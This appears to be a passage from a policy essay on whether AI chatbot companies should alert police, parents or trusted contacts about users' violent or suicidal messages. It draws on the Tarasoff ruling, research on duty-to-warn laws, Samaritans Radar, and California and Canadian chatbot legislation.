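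How reasonable it is to accept needless warnings depends on how many are given for each killer found. If therapists are right one time in ten, they break the confidence of nine harmless patients for each dangerous one. The court was not contemplating anything like the 65,000 false alarms per attacker in the earlier example of planned attacks. The problem there is the low base rate, not the number of users, since a warning with a one-in-ten chance of being right is just as justified whether a thousand therapists give one or a million do. The court's argument could therefore extend to cases that survive a careful human review, but not to alerts that no one has reviewed.

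Not every chat points to an identifiable victim. Suppose Mark, the invented patient, had typed that he would kill his former manager. If he had mentioned his old employer, the AI company could probably work out who the manager was. If he had written only that everyone at his old workplace deserved to suffer, there would be no single person to warn, and the police would be the obvious people to tell. Since Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI no longer requires a user to have discussed a target before it refers them. That makes sense for mass attacks, but it moves OpenAI further from the situation the court considered.

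The psychologist in the Tarasoff case told the police about the threat, but that didn't save Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents complained that nobody had told her. The published procedures of OpenAI and Anthropic mention the police but don't seem to mention warning possible victims. That may be wise, because someone who got an email from an AI company saying that a person wanted to kill them might well take it for a scam. The company could also contact the wrong person or reveal who had made the threat. But if the company tells only the police, the referral can help only if officers can do something useful with it.

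### Whether a duty to warn backfires

Justice Clark, who dissented in the Tarasoff case, predicted that the new duty would lead to more violence. He argued that dangerous patients would avoid therapy or hide their thoughts, and therapists would lose the trust they needed to treat them.

Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, tested this prediction on American homicides. After the ruling, some states required therapists to warn, some only permitted it, and others had no clear rule. As an earlier version of the study explains (*Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law*, 2011), Edwards compared each state's homicide rates before and after its law changed, using data from 1981 to 2003. The comparison allowed for national trends and for factors such as unemployment, drugs and police spending. In states with a mandatory duty, the homicide rate rose by about 5%, or roughly 0.4 deaths per 100,000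 people. Laws that only permitted a warning had no statistically significant effect.

His explanation, which is close to Clark's, is that therapists tell patients about the law, and patients then keep their violent thoughts to themselves or stay away from therapy. Therapists may also avoid asking about such thoughts, or turn risky patients down. He cites a survey in which 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, although he notes that therapists had a reason to exaggerate.

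In the earlier version, the effect was larger for killings in which the victim wasn't a stranger, as we would expect if the laws mattered mostly for people a patient might name in therapy. The laws also had little apparent connection with manslaughter, car theft, larceny or robbery, so the effect probably didn't just reflect a general rise in crime.

However, the effect is suspiciously large. Edwards cites an estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides in the United Kingdom. If the American share were similar, a 5% rise in all homicides would mean killings by this group had risen by half. The laws could also have affected people who never entered treatment, but the rise is still a lot to attribute to therapists' warnings. The coding of the laws is also debatable, since Edwards counted four states as having a probable duty when their courts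 had only suggested they would adopt one. Comparisons of this kind can also mislead when states adopt a law in different years and its effect changes over time.

Even if the estimate is too high, the mechanism is plausible and could apply to chatbots. A man who has told nobody else about his violent thoughts might stop telling a chatbot if he learned that the company had to report him. Whether that would make him more dangerous depends on whether talking to the chatbot was helping him, and there is much less evidence that chatbots help than that therapy does. Companies might also respond as Edwards thinks some therapists did, by having the chatbot end any conversation about violence. His results favour permitting reports over requiring them, but only weakly, because his estimate for the permissive laws was too imprecise to show that they are harmless.

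### Suicide

The Tarasoff argument depends on the potential victim being a third party who has no say in the matter. With suicide, the person at risk is the user whose confidence the company would break. The company can't justify disclosure as giving up one person's privacy to save another's life, so it has to show that telling someone is better for the user.

The law has long let therapists tell others about a suicidal patient in some circumstances. The California evidence rule that the court cited removes a patient's privilege if the patient is dangerous "to himself" and disclosure is necessary to prevent the danger. The Connecticut and Florida statutes that Edwards quotes also allow a therapist to break confidence when the patient is the one at risk. These rules permit disclosure in particular settings, but they don't establish that it is usually the right choice.

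Autonomy is the main reason to keep quiet. An adult who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years may have good reasons for choosing who knows about them, such as a job, a custody dispute or a bad experience in hospital. The usual reply is that what someone wants in a crisis isn't a settled choice. Suicidal thinking often subsides within hours, so a friend who gets someone through the evening may be protecting what that person will want tomorrow. This argument is persuasive for a phone call from a friend, but much less so for an involuntary admission, which can affect someone's life long after the crisis would have passed, or for a user whose suicidal thoughts are stable and who mentions them only in passing.

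Prior consent removes much of the conflict. If Mark had named his brother as a contact in the spring, messaging his brother in the autumn would carry out Mark's own decision, even if Mark regretted it that night. Users of OpenAI's Trusted Contact can delete their contact even during a crisis, so OpenAI could offer a version in which a removal takes effect only after a day. Some users would want that protection from themselves, but it should be an extra option, not the default, because a user whose contact had become abusive would need to remove them immediately.

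The case for telling someone is stronger when the user is a minor. Parents are responsible for their children's safety, and a 14-year-old may not be able to judge how much harm keeping a secret could do. If teenagers could name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, reviewers would have someone else to contact when a parent is causing the distress.

The hardest case is an adult who appears to be about to act, has named no contact and ignores the helpline. The best argument for calling emergency services is that there is little time for anything milder, but that urgency doesn't make the call more likely to work. Given the evidence that involuntary admission harmed borderline patients, a company should at least have the chatbot ask directly whether the person is safe and offer to help them call someone before sending anyone to their home. If the answers suggest that the person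 is about to die, calling emergency services seems justified even without consent, since the alternative is to leave them alone in danger.

### Samaritans Radar and the question of who agreed

Samaritans, a British suicide-prevention charity, learned in 2014 how much it matters who consents to monitoring. That October it launched Samaritans Radar, a Twitter app that anyone could sign up for. The app scanned the tweets of the people a user followed and emailed the user when a tweet contained phrases suggesting distress. The people who wrote the tweets hadn't agreed to this, and the app didn't tell them.

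Although the tweets were public, someone who posts about a bad night doesn't normally expect software to pick out the post and alert their followers. Critics also pointed out that a stalker or a bully could sign up as easily as a friend, and would then learn when their target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app within two weeks and later closed it for good.

Radar and Trusted Contact both alert someone who may know the person at risk and ask them to check in. With Trusted Contact, that person chooses who gets the alert, while with Radar the recipients chose whom to monitor. A chat is also more private than a tweet, so an AI company that alerted people the user hadn't chosen would have a weaker defence than Samaritans did.

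Researchers who survey suicidal people on their phones ask for consent first. In 2021, Nock, Kleiman and colleagues published a consensus statement on such studies. Their panel of 24 experts, including clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with lived experience, agreed on what consent should cover, how staff should review the answers and how they should respond to different levels of risk.

Promises about response times are an important part of such consent. A participant who reports strong suicidal intent at midnight may assume that someone will phone. If staff don't read the answers until morning, that belief could stop the participant from calling a crisis line. Researchers can prevent this by explaining in advance when they read the answers, who will respond and how soon. OpenAI similarly publishes a one-hour target for reviewing Trusted Contact cases. Most chatbot users have no such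 information, so someone who types a goodbye message may not know whether a person will see it.

### What the law requires

Most current rules either permit a company to tell others or require it only to point the user towards help.

| Rule | Status | Pointing the user to help | Telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | In force | No requirement | Permits disclosure to the authorities in an emergency |
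| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | In force | No requirement in this article | Requires notice to the authorities about suspected serious threats to life or safety |
| California SB 243 | Approved October 2025 | Requires referral to a crisis service | No requirement |
| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Requires built-in mental health resources for minors | Requires alerts to parents about self-harm |
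| Canada's Bill C-34 | Introduced June 2026 | Would require referral to a crisis service | Regulator would issue guidelines on notifying the police |

Van Dort explains in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that the US Stored Communications Act generally bars providers from giving customers' messages to the government. However, they may disclose messages if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury to "any person" requires disclosure without delay. That wording covers suicidal users as well as possible victims. Canadian law also permits emergency disclosure without requiring it, so OpenAI broke no Canadian law when it decided not to report the Tumbler Ridge suspect.

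The European rule goes further, but it concerns suspected crimes, so it wouldn't cover suicide. It was also written for services that host users' content, and a private conversation with a chatbot may not count as hosted content.

Van Dort wants lawmakers to require companies to report serious threats. Her model is the American system for child abuse material, in which companies must report what they find to a national tipline but don't have to search for it. For threats, a body of experts would decide what to pass to the police. This would take the decision away from companies that have little expertise, and outside experts might apply more consistent standards. But child abuse images are illegal in themselves, whereas a violent message may be a threat, a joke or a chapter of a thriller. Van Dort suggests that the law could require companies to report content their algorithms flag as a serious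 threat. If companies reported it before a person had reviewed it, the tipline could receive hundreds of thousands of harmless chats a week, and strangers would read all of them.

Canada has so far proposed guidelines on notifying the police, which are weaker than a duty to do so. Under Bill C-34, a new Digital Safety Commission would regulate social media and chatbots (DLA Piper, 2026). According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the national police about someone who may kill or seriously harm another person. BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons* also describes a duty to direct users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intent to harm. Setting up the commission would take about 18 months (The Canadian Press, *Feds' AI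 bill good 'first step'*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general wanted stronger measures, and in September asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

The bill would also require companies to disclose their reporting thresholds, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Disclosure would help users decide what to confide, but it could also help someone planning an attack avoid being reported. Companies should therefore probably describe the kinds of danger they report without publishing the exact signs they look for.

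California has gone further for minors with SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, which requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, gave companies 12 hours to alert parents after a child's account showed a substantial risk, and applied only if the account was connected to a parent's. Suicidal intent can rise and fall much faster than that, but a much shorter limit would leave less time for human review.

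A law that penalizes companies only for failing to warn will encourage them to send too many alerts. Under the threshold rule, the harm of a false alarm falls close to zero for the company but stays the same for the teenager. Clark made the same point about therapists, whom he expected to settle most doubts by protecting themselves. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by protecting companies that follow a careful, documented review process, even when the decision turns out to be wrong. The Tarasoff majority gave therapists similar protection, since a wrong judgement alone isn't enough to prove negligence.

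More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 American states, with separate categories for detecting harm and for harm to others. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), wants Congress to impose a duty of care towards minors. Companies would have to take precautions against foreseeable harm, test their chatbots for it and publish the results.

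The duty of care in this proposal is different from a duty to warn. It concerns harm that the product itself might cause, so a company could comply by fixing the chatbot's replies without telling anyone about a conversation. That avoids most confidentiality problems, but it wouldn't help when a user is planning an attack and a well-behaved chatbot can't talk them out of it.

### What SB 243 means by "evidence-based"

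California's SB 243 comes closer than any other law to requiring a clinical instrument. It requires operators of companion chatbots to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but it doesn't define the phrase, name an instrument, set a minimum accuracy or require a clinician to take part.

The word "measuring" gives some support to the stricter reading because it suggests a scale, and the Columbia scale grades suicidal thoughts. A company that used the scale could also cite a large body of research if someone sued. But most of that research involves people who answered the scale's questions. Inferring a grade from unprompted messages is a different method with much less evidence behind it, so a company could use the Columbia scale this way and still not be using an evidence-based method.

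Under the looser reading, any documented method will do if there is decent evidence that it works on chats. This fits the text better, since lawmakers who wanted a particular kind of instrument could have said so. A classifier that clinicians had checked against a random sample of real conversations would probably qualify, but an untested list of keywords wouldn't. Until a court or regulator settles this, a careful company would record what its monitor measures, how it tested the monitor and how often the monitor was wrong.

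The bill's history may explain why the requirement is so vague. An earlier version would have made operators report how often suicidal ideation occurred and undergo regular third-party audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, so measurement had an obvious purpose. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to a later California Legislature analysis. The final law still requires measurement but doesn't require operators to report the results.

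From 1 July 2027, operators must instead send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report. The report must give the number of crisis referrals they showed users in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation. It must not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from it. A company could double its count by lowering its threshold for showing referrals, and outsiders would not know whether it was reaching more people in danger or interrupting more people who were not, such as novelists writing about suicide.

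Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, and excludes customer service bots and many video game characters. Whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT may depend on how courts read that definition.

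### The civil-liberties objection

Many people use chatbots to think out loud, like the woman arrested in Florida, who used AI as a diary. Civil libertarians can object that monitoring intrudes on this private space and treats everyone in it as a suspect. A therapist learns of a threat because a patient chose to come in and talk, whereas a monitor reads everyone's messages in case one is dangerous. In the United States, the police would normally need a warrant to read a person's private messages. If a company voluntarily reads them and reports the worst, the police get much of the same information without a warrant.

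The objection also concerns later uses of the software, since a system built to detect suicidal users and planned attacks could just as easily detect drug use, illegal abortions or plans for a protest. A user has little protection against this if the company's own policy is the only limit, because the company can rewrite the policy.

The case for disclosure is that confidentiality has never been absolute, even for therapists, and that an attacker's intended victims have rights too. Companies already scan chats to enforce their rules, so the choice is often whether to act on a serious threat that staff have already read. A company would struggle to explain to a victim's family why an employee who knew about a specific plan kept quiet to protect the attacker's privacy.

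This reply justifies reporting a specific, serious threat that a person has reviewed. It doesn't justify scanning everything for every possible crime, and it is weaker for suicide, where no third party's life is at stake. It would also be weaker if a law required companies to search private chats and report what they found. The companies would then arguably be searching on the government's behalf, which could raise constitutional problems in the United States. The child abuse law that Van Dort uses as a model doesn't require companies to search.

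Much of the remaining objection concerns safeguards. A company can tell users in plain language, before they confide anything, which dangers it may report and to whom. It can limit reports to threats to life and send the police only the messages they need, with enough of the chatbot's replies to make sense of them. It can let outside auditors check a sample of its decisions. It can also notify users after a report, unless that would endanger someone, so that anyone reported by mistake has a chance to correct the record.
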